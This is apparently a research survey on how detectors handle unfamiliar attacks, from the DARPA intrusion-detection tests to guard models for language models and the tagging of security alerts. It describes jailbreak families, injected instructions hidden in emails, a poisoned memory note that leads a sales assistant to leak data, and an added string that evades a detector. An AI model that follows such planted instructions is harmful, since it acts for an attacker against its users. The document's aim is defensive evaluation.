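Suppose OpenMax halves the three highest scores in the earlier example. Benign falls to 1.15, injection to 1.05 and jailbreak to 0.95, and "unknown" receives the 3.15 removed from them. Softmax over the five classes then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.70 and benign less than 0.10.

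OpenMax rejected unknown and fooling images significantly better than a softmax threshold did, but it does worse when a new class closely resembles a known one. Bendale and Boult give the example of an unfamiliar kind of shark, whose pattern of scores may be too close to a known shark's for OpenMax to reject it. For such cases they keep an uncertainty threshold as well. They also expect OpenMax to miss an image altered to pass for a closely related class. An attacker who words a request like ordinary customer correspondence is trying to do much the same thing, and a distance measure offers little protection if the attempt succeeds.

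### Tests that deliberately included new attacks

Researchers had measured the problem in network security long before they had this theory. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored two large tests of intrusion detection systems, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran them. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the first, from 1998. The laboratory built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base, with software simulating secretaries, programmers and managers. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with the attacks marked, then ran them on two weeks of unmarked traffic that included some new attack types.

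The attacks fell into four categories: probes, which scan a network for weak points; denial of service; remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine; and user-to-root attacks, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers. For each category, the researchers averaged the results of the two best systems at 10 false alarms a day. These systems detected 63 to 93 percent of the old attacks, depending on the category. They detected fewer than 25 percent of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks, but their detection rate for new probes and user-to-root attacks was not significantly lower than for old ones.

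Detection differed between categories because the attacks left different traces. New user-to-root attacks exploited different flaws from the old ones, but many still ended by opening an administrator's command line, which some systems already looked for. New probes used the same network services as old probes. By contrast, almost every system missed the mailbomb attack, which sent about 10,000 identical messages to one user within seconds. The three best systems labelled every connection from nine attack types as normal traffic. Even a minor change to an old attack could hide it. Most systems missed one old attack when the attackers downloaded smaller files than in the training data.

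In DARPA's second test, which concentrated on new attacks, eight groups ran 18 systems against more than 200 attacks of 58 types (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000, *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*). The *false negative rate*, the share of attacks that a detector fails to flag, averaged 28 percent on old attacks and 81 percent on new ones for the best system in each category. The scoring was lenient, because it counted only the attacks that each system's developers had designed it to detect. No system detected any attacks of ten of the types.

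Some of these failures had nothing to do with classification. One attack sent forged replies in ARP, the protocol that machines on a local network use to find each other's hardware addresses, and many systems didn't monitor ARP. An "unknown" class can't help if the classifier never receives the evidence. Other attacks left evidence that the systems had no rules to detect. The 1999 test introduced attacks on Windows NT, and participants missed many of them, partly because they had little experience with its logs. A later analysis found that rules written for the specific attacks could have caught all but two of them, with far fewer than 10 false alarms a day. Some of the gap between old and new attacks therefore came from the unfamiliar operating system.

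The 1999 KDD Cup, a public contest to classify network connections, also used data from the DARPA project. According to the UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the training data contained 24 attack types and the test data added 14 more. Elkan (1999) reports in *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* that the winning entry put 92.7 percent of the 311,029 test connections in the right category, and 99.5 percent of the normal ones. But it labelled 14,527 of the 16,189 remote-to-local connections as normal and only 1,360 correctly.

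The results don't separate old attack types from new ones, so it is unknown how much of that failure the new types account for. The category also made up only 0.23 percent of the training examples, compared with 5.2 percent of the test. The overall score hid the problem because nearly three-quarters of the test connections were denial-of-service attacks, most of which the entry recognised easily.

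Bouzida and Cuppens (2006), in *Detecting Known and Novel Network Intrusions*, used the same data to try a simple form of abstention. Their classifier was a decision tree, which sorts connections by a series of rules. The standard version assigns a connection that matches no rule to a default class, in this case "normal". Bouzida and Cuppens changed the default to "new". This reduced the number of user-to-root connections the tree missed in the test from 189 of 228 (83 percent) to 50 (22 percent), without any new examples of attacks.

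The same change did almost nothing for remote-to-local attacks. The contest's organisers had reduced each connection to 41 features, and in that form many of these attacks looked the same as normal connections from the training data. More features would expose some of them, but others can't be detected from the traffic at all, because an intruder's session with a stolen password may look exactly like one by the account's owner. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) later applied a method with a guaranteed limit on open space risk to the KDD data. The method performed better than a standard classifier without such a limit, and its advantage grew as the researchers raised the penalty for misclassifying unknown attacks.

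These tests withheld several attack types at once. In a *held-out-type test*, researchers remove one attack type from the training data and test the detector on it. They have since used this design for attacks on language models. It cleanly separates the attack types in the training data from the new one, but the test designer still picks the new type from known attacks.

### Malware classifiers over time

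Testing a classifier on samples that appeared after its training data avoids that choice, because malware authors decide what is new. Many published tests have not done this. Published F1 scores for Android malware classification went as high as 0.99 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of malware caught). In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked whether such scores meant the problem was solved, and concluded that two common mistakes had inflated them.

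One mistake is to shuffle several years of apps and split them at random, so that the classifier trains on some apps that appeared after the ones in its test. It may then recognise a family in the test only because it has trained on later members of that family, which would be impossible in real use. The other mistake is to test with an unrealistic proportion of malware. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of malware and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless apps. If half the test apps are malware, its F1 score is 0.95. If one in ten is malware, its score falls to 0.79 because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms.

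Pendlebury and colleagues built a framework that enforces a realistic order and mix of samples, and used it to test three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning three years. The framework also measures how performance decays as the apps get newer, and how well possible remedies work. One remedy is active learning, in which people label selected new samples and developers retrain the classifier on them. An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. Retraining depends on someone finding and labelling the new samples, so it cannot help with the first appearance of a new kind of attack.

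### The cost of asking a person

Sending every uncertain input to a person would catch more new attacks, but reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless inputs because these far outnumber attacks. Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks of a new kind. Its detector abstains on 70 of those attacks and on 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. Reviewers then receive 10,069 requests to find 70 attacks, or about 144 reviews for each attack found, and the other 30 attacks still get through. At two minutes per review, the work takes about 336 hours.

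This result depends more on the rarity of attacks than on the quality of the detector. Even if the detector abstained on all 100 attacks, reviewers would still read about 10,000 benign requests. For one review in ten to turn up an attack, the detector would have to catch the same 70 attacks while sending only 630 benign requests, or 0.063 percent, to review. A stricter threshold usually reduces both the benign requests sent to review and the attacks caught.

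The DARPA tests used a far stricter standard than 1 percent. In 1998 there were about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so 10 false alarms a day amounted to a rate of 0.015 percent. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 150 false alarms. Lippmann and colleagues' report on the 1998 test considered a system almost unusable if it raised hundreds of false alarms a day, because analysts would spend hours dismissing alerts and stop believing them. The false alarm rates measured in the test may have been lower than they would be on real traffic, because the artificial traffic was light and fairly steady.

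A team can reduce the amount of reading by grouping similar inputs first, as van Liebergen and colleagues did with unnamed malware, but this helps little if the 70 attacks are unrelated.

### Unusual and malicious

A more radical approach is to model only normal activity and raise an alarm at anything sufficiently different. Such an anomaly detector needs no list of attack types. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the best-known objection to this approach in *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper on network intrusion detection. They argued that machine learning is better at finding more examples of something familiar than at finding something new. They also noted that mistakes have far more serious consequences in intrusion detection than in, say, product recommendations. Ordinary network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common, and an alarm that shows only that some traffic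 is unusual leaves the operator to work out whether it is an attack.

*Learning intrusion detection* (Laskov, Düssel and colleagues, 2005) compared methods that learn from labelled attacks with methods that use no labels, on data from the KDD Cup. The labelled methods were much better on known attack types, and the best of them caught 95 percent of attacks while wrongly flagging 1 percent of normal connections. On unknown types, their performance dropped sharply, to roughly the level of the unlabelled methods, which did about equally well on both. A team that chose unlabelled methods would therefore lose accuracy on known attacks and, on the whole, do no better against new ones.

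The researchers had also set the share of attacks in their samples at 5 percent, which means five out of six alarms from the best labelled method would be real. If one connection in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Sommer and Paxson's point about the consequences of mistakes therefore applies even to a detector with low error rates. They also considered the DARPA and KDD data too old to support conclusions about modern networks.

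The best anomaly-detection result in the DARPA tests came from a system with a narrow task. In 1998, one group modelled the normal sequences of events that particular Unix programs left in a machine's audit log. Its system caught all 22 user-to-root attacks on that machine, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to give a detector a narrow scope and understand why it works. A single program behaves much more predictably than a whole network. A language-model assistant that answers questions on any subject has a wide range of normal inputs, so the approach seems more promising for something like the sequence of tools an agent calls while it processes an invoice.

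Anomaly detection can also work alongside a classifier of known attacks. Bouzida and Cuppens argued for this combination. Their decision tree learned both normal traffic and known attacks, and labeled anything that matched neither as "new". Known attacks then keep their names and response plans, and analysts investigate only the traffic labeled "new". They still have to decide whether each new pattern is an attack or previously unrecorded harmless activity, a problem Bouzida and Cuppens left to later work.

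## How well do detectors of prompt attacks catch unfamiliar types?

In one test, a jailbreak detector missed at most 8 percent of any attack type withheld from its training. In another, a detector missed 99.8 percent of one family of jailbreaks. Much of the difference comes from how unfamiliar the attacks really were and how many false alarms the researchers allowed.

### Lists of harms and lists of methods

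Developers often add a guard model to an application, a separate model that reads the user's request or the main model's answer and decides whether to let it through. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is the best-known early example. Its prompt lists and describes harm categories. It replies "safe" or "unsafe", and if unsafe, it adds the category's code. The first version had six categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and the third had 14. Meta also used the categories to label the training examples. A developer can add a category to the prompt, but the model then has only a description of it, with no training examples.

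Llama Guard's categories cover what an attacker wants to obtain, but not the method. An attacker can ask for the same weapon-making instructions through role play, in an unusual language or with a false claim of authority, and the harm category stays the same. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guarding the Guardrails* that harm categories are little help against a jailbreak spread over several messages, because the harm becomes explicit only late in the conversation. Some attacks involve no listed harm at all. For example, a hidden instruction in an email might make an assistant translate the email when the user asked for a summary. The attacker has taken control of the assistant, but no harm list includes translation.

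Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that Llama Guard flagged 97.4 percent of plain harmful requests, but only 28.9 percent of jailbreaks, 27.4 percent of indirect injections and 15.2 percent of attempts to extract hidden information. It wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless prompts. Meta built Llama Guard to recognise harmful content, so the low figures mostly reflect what its list of harms covers.

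Current guard models differ in how they use category lists. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems using one taxonomy of 11 harms and another of 13 jailbreak techniques. Among these systems, Llama Guard 4 has a fixed list of harms. Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" verdict between safe and unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the developer writes, so a new category takes effect as soon as the developer describes it. Dedicated detectors such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2 give the probability that a text is an attack but no category. Developers also use general models such as GPT-5.2 as guards by asking them whether a text is harmful.

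### Five jailbreak types withheld in turn

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested a detector on jailbreak types left out of its training, with very good results. They combined two public collections, with a total of 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, to tell the two apart. When they split the data at random, so that every type could appear in both training and test, BERT missed an average of 1.7 percent of jailbreaks over 30 runs.

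They then withheld five types in turn, retraining BERT each time:

| Type withheld | Group | Labelled examples | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Pretending | 112 | 4% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 38 | 0% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 22 | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 34 | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 10 | 8% |

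BERT did worst on ethical appeals, which give the targeted model a moral argument for breaking its rules. Hawkins and colleagues describe this type as the least like the others, and conclude that detectors are less likely to catch jailbreaks with more distinct strategies.

Three of the five types belong to the privilege escalation group, in which the attacker pretends that the model has special powers or permissions. Whenever the researchers withheld one of these types, the two closely related types stayed in the training data. Both of the 0 percent results come from this group. Training on similar attacks may explain the low rates in the table, and if so, those rates may not apply to an unlisted attack.

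The labels are another weakness. Only some of the jailbreaks had labels, so the researchers trained further classifiers to label the rest. Those classifiers were more than 80 percent accurate for every type, but this figure means little for a rare type. If one jailbreak in 50 is an ethical appeal, a classifier that never finds any is still 98 percent accurate. Any ethical appeals the classifier missed would have stayed in the training data, so the type would not have been entirely new to BERT.

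The researchers left out some types that might have been harder to detect. One group, attention shifting, disguises the request as another task, such as continuing a text. It had only 14 labelled examples across six types, too few for a test. The jailbreaks in the collections also often mention OpenAI, ethics and guidelines. A detector that has learned those words will probably recognise a new type of jailbreak written in the same style, but may miss an attack that uses none of them.

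### Withholding whole datasets

A stricter test withholds an entire dataset from training, so the detector can't learn its style and formatting. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. He trained simple classifiers on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a prompt. He scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when he withheld each dataset in turn. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

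The effect varied widely between datasets. On one mixed set of jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts, the classifier was 94.5 percent accurate when it had trained on other prompts from that set and 69.1 percent accurate when it had not. On another set, accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent. A classifier on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9 percent of the injections in one dataset, while a classifier on a smaller Qwen model detected none.

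The drop may occur partly because classifiers learn to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a classifier could infer the label of any prompt in these datasets from its source. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time. He does not claim these shortcuts cause the whole drop, because removing 14 suspected ones barely changed the results. He also tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap.

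Fomin then withheld whole categories of attack, with all their datasets. The table compares the accuracy of the classifiers in the two tests:

| Category | One dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

For jailbreaks and indirect injections, withholding the rest of the category made a difference of only about one point, so training on one jailbreak dataset had evidently helped little with another. Withholding mattered more for plain harmful requests because the two datasets in that category closely resembled each other, much like the privilege escalation jailbreaks in Hawkins and colleagues' test. An attack's category label is therefore a poor guide to how unfamiliar the attack will be to a detector.

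Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also tested detectors on datasets not used in training. The training set had only 694 prompts but included both harmful requests and injections, so the test introduced new datasets but no new broad types of attack. One of their stronger detectors combined RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with hand-written rules. At a 5 percent false positive rate, it caught 96 percent of attacks from the datasets used in training, 59 percent of harmful requests from a new dataset and 31 percent of injections from another.

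No detector did best on every test, so a team that chose one from a single benchmark could easily choose badly. One test mixed injections with harmless prompts that contained suspicious words such as "ignore". A simple model based on word frequencies got the best overall score on it, ahead of much larger models. A ready-made detector from the company Protect AI caught none of the injections in that test at a 1 percent false positive rate, but it was close to the best on a more conventional set of injections.

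### Detection with few false alarms

A detector can have a high AUC and still catch very few attacks. Suppose every attack of some type scores higher than 92 percent of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8 percent. The AUC for that type is 0.92. But if a team can tolerate false alarms on only 5 percent of harmless prompts, it has to set the threshold above the scores of all these attacks, and the detector catches none of them.

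Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found similar real cases. They tested four detectors that examine a language model's internal workings, using four older models and twelve jailbreak families. They set the thresholds on prompts from real users, aiming for 1 or 5 percent false positives. The best average AUC across the families was 0.962, but at 1 percent false positives no detector caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks on average.

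The most extreme results came from a family of attacks that wrap a harmful request in a template and add a string of text at the end. On Llama 3, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for this family but caught only 0.2 percent of its attacks at the 5 percent setting. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4 percent of them when its false positive rate was 5.4 percent, and all of them when the rate was 7.6 percent.

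The researchers also applied the template to 850 different harmful requests. MTK on Llama 3 caught 0.7 percent of them with the added string and 96.9 percent without it. The requests were the same each time, so the gap in detection came from the method of attack.

The jailbreak methods were largely new to the detectors, although the study did not formally hold out attack types for testing. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmful and 800 harmless examples, and the harmful ones come from general collections of harmful requests. Another detector, a simple classifier trained on the same examples, also had large gaps in detecting attack families absent from its training data. Some of the requests behind the jailbreaks may still have been familiar, because one collection supplied material for both the examples and the attacks.

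Adding examples of a new attack does not reliably help a detector catch it, and can make the detector worse at catching other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful examples with prompts in the form of the attack family it kept missing. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, detection of that family fell from 43.8 to 32.4 percent, and the average for the other eleven fell from 47.2 to 9.5 percent. A team that updates a detector for a new category therefore has to retest it on the old ones.

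### Detectors as released

Waibl and colleagues tested guard models as released, so they did not control which attacks the models had trained on. Several of the public datasets they used date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may well have trained their models on these datasets. The results therefore show how the models handle a range of published attacks, but not how they handle new ones.

Qwen3Guard did best on plain harmful requests, catching 94.9 percent with no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts. Jailbreaks were much harder. The commercial detector Lakera Guard caught 95.3 percent of them but also flagged 81.9 percent of harmless requests written like jailbreaks. The median rate of such false alarms was 50.4 percent among specialised detectors and 14.2 percent among general models. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5 percent of jailbreaks, with a false alarm rate of 15.9 percent.

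These rates depend on whether an attack is defined by its harm or its method. Waibl and colleagues labelled harmless requests in jailbreak form as harmless because they were measuring detection of harmful intent. A team that treats any attempt to manipulate its model as an attack would count many of those alarms as correct.

The same distinction affected the prompt injection results. PIGuard, a dedicated detector, caught 92.1 percent of injections with 0.3 percent false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2 percent. But the researchers had asked the general models whether a text was harmful, and an injection can be harmless in itself. They acknowledge that asking about injection instead might have narrowed the gap.

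One of the 13 jailbreak techniques changes how the text looks on the page. Although this technique had been published and the taxonomy had a category for it, 17 of the 19 detectors caught less than half of the prompts that used it.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors from Protect AI and Meta. It set each detector's threshold on a clean benchmark, aiming for 1 percent false positives, and kept that threshold for the other test sets. The detectors missed 1 to 97 percent of attacks, depending on the detector and the test set. On average, they rated the attacks they missed as at least 99 percent likely to be harmless.

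A rule that sends low-confidence prompts to a person would therefore catch few of these attacks. The usual measure of calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with how often they turn out right, can hide the problem. One detector had a calibration error of 0.91 on attacks alone but only 0.06 on a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, because the harmless prompts were much more numerous and dominated the average.

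### Putting the taxonomy in the prompt

A general model can read a taxonomy while checking a prompt, without retraining. To test whether this helps, Giarrusso and colleagues used dialogues in which 48 master's students had tried to jailbreak an Italian language model. They sorted the students' techniques into seven families, including persuasion, impersonation and obfuscation. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked it whether the user was attempting a jailbreak.

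GPT-5 recognised 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9 percent) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0 percent) with it. The taxonomy helped in 13 cases and hurt in 2, while GPT-5 missed 18 attacks both times. If the taxonomy made no difference and the dialogues were independent, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1 percent of the time. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, identifying on average 22 percent of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26 percent with it.

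The test included no harmless dialogues, so it could not show whether the taxonomy also made GPT-5 more likely to flag innocent users. In Fomin's experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the one of three prompts that caught the most indirect injections also caused the most false alarms. A basic prompt caught 11.0 percent of the injections and wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of harmless texts. A prompt that named indirect injection raised detection to 23.5 percent and cut false alarms to 0.5 percent. A prompt that told the model to act as a security analyst raised detection to 93.0 percent, but the model then flagged 18.9 percent of harmless texts, including 91.1 percent of the harmless emails in one dataset.

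Giving models a list of harms has produced mixed results. Waibl and colleagues tested four general models on 1,400 plain requests, using a long prompt with and without their 11 harm categories. Adding the categories raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 86.1 to 89.8 percent and gpt-oss-120b's from 91.8 to 93.6 percent. Mistral Large 3 fell from 96.4 to 93.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 84.5 percent. Three of the four models did better with a short prompt and no list than with the long prompt and the categories, even though the researchers had built the test set from those categories.

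None of these experiments tested an attack that was missing from the list in the prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues had refined their taxonomy with attacks from the same student challenge, so it fit the test unusually well. A more relevant experiment would remove one family of attacks from the taxonomy and compare how well the model catches that family when given the full taxonomy, the shortened one or none. A model that treats the list as complete could do worse with the shortened taxonomy than with none.

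### When a held-out-type test predicts performance

A held-out-type test can predict how a detector will do on an unlisted attack if the attack differs from the training data about as much as the withheld type did. Nobody can check this before the attack appears, but researchers can avoid making the test too easy. They can withhold close relatives along with the chosen type, use a dataset from a different source, and search the training data by hand for mislabeled examples. They should also report results for each type separately, because the false negative rate in Hawkins and colleagues' test averaged 3.2 percent but was 8 percent for the most distinctive type.

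The test should also use the threshold that the detector will have in service. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on a tidy collection of instructions, aiming for 5 percent false positives, but MTK then flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of real users' prompts. It caught 93.3 percent of jailbreaks on Llama 3 with that threshold, compared with 74.2 percent when the threshold was set on real users' prompts. A held-out-type test with a threshold set on the tidy collection would therefore overstate how many attacks the detector can catch at an acceptable false-positive rate.

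Researchers could also test detectors on attacks newer than their training data, as they do with malware classifiers. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats jailbreak detection as a task in which the mix of prompts changes over time. But such a test includes only attacks that somebody noticed and recorded, and existing benchmarks cover only part of what attackers can do. Attackers who adapt to a particular detector will also use a different mix of methods from the one in the test.

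For these reasons, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If a detector misses most attacks of a withheld type, it has a demonstrated weakness and may well miss other unfamiliar attacks too. But a detector may catch every attack of a withheld type only because its training data contained something similar.

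## What happens to an alert when no label fits?

A security product usually takes an alert's label from the detection rule that raised it, and whoever wrote the rule chose that label in advance. If an unlisted attack raises an alert at all, it has triggered a rule for another attack or for unusual activity in general, and the alert gets that rule's label. The label can affect who sees the alert, how soon, and which other alerts appear beside it.

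### How a rule gets its tag

A detection rule is a search that runs over records of activity. One rule from Carbon Black, a product that monitors individual computers, looks for a Windows utility clearing the system's logs and excludes a few common legitimate uses. The rule's author tagged it with the ATT&CK technique Indicator Removal, which at the time belonged to the tactic Defense Evasion.

Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, explain that analysts typically choose these tags by hand, using their own judgement. They studied rules from Carbon Black, and from Splunk and Elastic, which both sell software that collects an organisation's logs and searches them for attacks. About 84 percent of the tagged rules had a single technique. The others had several, sometimes because the rule was broad. One Splunk rule, which looks for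 certain Windows system processes starting the command-line tool PowerShell, had six techniques from five tactics. Which of them applies depends on the process involved, but the rule's author had to choose the tags without knowing which process that would be.

Automatic tagging has similar problems. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) used language models to tag rules, and the models made mistakes because many ATT&CK techniques have very similar descriptions. The human tags used to check the models were also incomplete. One rule lacked the Brute Force tag, although the technique was relevant.

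Someone writing a rule to detect attacks on AI systems may have to use a category meant for something else. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes a program that generates rules from simulated attacks. The program files prompt injection under T1190, the technique it also uses for injection attacks on websites, and abuse of very long prompts under denial of service. Both choices are defensible, but an analyst who filters alerts by technique will find prompt injections mixed with attacks on web applications.

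### Microsoft's list of AI alerts

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists the alerts that its Defender for Cloud product can raise about AI systems. In early 2026 it listed 17 alert types for AI applications and 12 for agents. They include jailbreak attempts, instructions in invisible characters, phishing links, and "wallet attacks", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill by sending huge numbers of requests. Each type has at least one ATT&CK tactic and a fixed severity.

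The list has no "other" type. An attack outside the named types can still trigger one of a few anomaly alerts, which respond to unusual request volumes, access patterns, tool use or exposure of sensitive data. The most useful for detecting an attack through an assistant's tools is probably "Anomalous tool invocation", which has Low severity and the tactic Execution. It is listed only for applications, and the only anomaly alert for agents responds to request volume. An attack that triggers none of the 29 types will raise no AI alert, although another part of the product may still detect it and raise its own alert.

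Some tactics fit their alerts loosely. When an application gives a user a known phishing link, Microsoft files the alert under Impact and adds the tag "Defacement". MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense also maps this alert to Defacement, a technique better known from vandalised websites. An analyst who relied on the tag might look for an altered web page when the problem was a corrupted data source.

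### One event, from alert to dashboard

Suppose a company's AI sales assistant keeps notes between conversations. An attacker hides an instruction in a supplier's document, and the assistant saves it as a note. Four days later, in another conversation, the assistant follows the note and emails a price list to an outside address. The company's taxonomy has no category for poisoned memory. We infer what happens to this event from vendors' documentation of how their products use tags, not from a recorded case.

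None of Microsoft's alert types covers saving a note. A filter might flag the hidden instruction as an injection, but if it doesn't, the first four days pass without an alert. The email might then trigger "Anomalous tool invocation". The Execution tag describes the tool use, but not the data theft or the note that caused it.

The alert's low severity will probably make it wait longer. Virkud and colleagues confirmed through Splunk's documentation and Carbon Black's staff that analysts should give low-scoring rules less priority. They also found that risk scores varied widely among rules with the same technique within a single product, so the tag does not set the severity. An unlisted attack gets the severity of whichever rule or alert type it triggers.

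The tag can matter more for routing. Microsoft Sentinel groups related alerts into incidents, and teams can write automation rules that assign an owner, change the severity or start an automated response based on an incident's tactics. If the company sends everything tagged Exfiltration to its data-protection team, that team will not receive this incident. Teams can also use automation rules to suppress noisy incidents, and a rule that closed all low-severity Execution incidents would close this one too. A missing tag has much the same effect as a wrong one, since an untagged incident can't match a rule that requires a particular tactic. Microsoft says "many" Defender for Cloud alerts include tactics, so some may have none.

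Sentinel also has workarounds. An automation rule can run when someone adds a tactic to an existing incident, so an analyst who later adds Exfiltration can still get the incident to the right team. Rules can also match an alert's name or a tag the team made up, such as "memory poisoning", so a team that already knows about an attack doesn't have to wait for a taxonomy to include it.

Tags also determine whether some products connect an alert with others. One of Splunk's default rules creates an incident if, over seven days, the events on one machine or account cover at least three ATT&CK tactics and come from at least four sources. It counts only events that have a tactic tag. Suppose the sales assistant runs on a server with three other events that week, each from a different source: one tagged Initial Access and two tagged Execution. The result depends on how the team's rule tagged the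 email:

| Tag on the email event | Tactics counted | Sources counted | Incident created? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Execution | 2 | 4 | No |
| None | 2 | 3 | No |

A wrong tag isn't always harmful here. If the rule's author had chosen Discovery, the events would have covered three tactics, so the incident would still have appeared. Splunk also lets teams create their own tagging frameworks, but those tags would not help because the default rule reads only the ATT&CK field.

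Another default Splunk rule adds up risk scores regardless of tags and creates an incident if the total exceeds 100 within 24 hours. Four events with scores of 30 would total 120 and trigger it if they all happened on one day, but not if they were spread over a week. Only the rule with the seven-day window could connect the events in a slow attack like this one, and that rule requires the tags.

Elastic's *Alerts in Different ATT&CK Tactics by Host* (2025) is a similar rule that raises a high-severity alert about a machine. It requires alerts from at least five rules, at least three tactics and an average risk score of at least 50. Because the score is an average, an extra alert can prevent the rule from firing. If five alerts that meet all the conditions each score 55, a sixth that scores 21 lowers the average to 49.3, and the machine no longer qualifies. An alert about an unlisted attack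 could have this effect if it came from a low-scoring rule.

A dashboard chart of alerts by tactic would count the event under Execution, so a manager would see one more alert of a familiar kind. According to Elastic's *MITRE coverage*, the coverage page counts only rules mapped to the framework on display. If a team wrote a working rule for memory poisoning but left the tag blank because nothing fit, the rule would not count in the team's coverage figures.

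### What technique coverage measures

Technique coverage, the share of a taxonomy's techniques with at least one rule, has become a common way to judge security products. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57 percent of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate the products they had deployed. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that some customers took 90 percent coverage to mean "90% secure".

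The researchers collected the rules in October 2022 and compared them with the 191 techniques in ATT&CK at the time. They then repeated the count using only the rules that vendors had scored as high risk or high severity. Risk combines severity with the likelihood that an alert is a real attack, and not every vendor provided both scores.

| Product | Tagged rules | Coverage, all rules | Coverage, high-risk rules | Coverage, high-severity rules |
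|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | no risk score | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% | no severity score |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% | 26% |

For Splunk and Elastic, about half of the covered techniques had only low- and medium-risk rules. The share was much smaller for Carbon Black, but its figure uses severity alone, so it isn't directly comparable with Splunk's. In each product, 10 to 13 percent of techniques had just one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, the misuse of trusted Windows programs.

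None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques (28 percent). Three of the researchers read the descriptions of these techniques to find out why. For 21 techniques, the known detection methods were ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Thirteen targeted infrastructure other than the monitored computers, and eight involved outside platforms such as social media, where a product that monitors a company's computers has little to observe. Some techniques lacked rules for more than one reason. A vendor that tried to cover them all would have to write many poor rules. Coverage, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of a product's quality.

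### Different tags for the same threat

Coverage figures are comparable only if vendors use the tags the same way. To check this, Virkud and colleagues looked for rules whose descriptions named the same threat, such as a piece of malware, a software flaw or a hacking group. They found 37 threats that at least two products named. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique. The products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37 threats, they shared 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5 percent.

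All three products had rules for nine of the threats, but all three agreed on only 4 of 141 labels. For the criminal group FIN7, they used 14 techniques between them and shared none.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because two vendors may write rules for different parts of a hacking group's activity. The researchers therefore also compared rules that detect the same behaviour. In one case, a single command would have triggered rules in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic tagged it as Access Token Manipulation, while Splunk tagged it with two other techniques.

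In another case, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic tagged the activity as Command and Control, and Splunk tagged it as Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic might conclude that the attacker was trying to control the machine, while one using Splunk might conclude that the attacker was stealing data. A routing rule for Exfiltration alerts would match only Splunk's. These were well-known attacks with several suitable categories, so an attack that fits no category seems likely to produce at least as much disagreement.

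MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that varied labels might not be a problem and could even be good. The researchers accept this when experienced analysts use the labels to explain an event, but they object to adding up the labels and treating the total as a measure of security.

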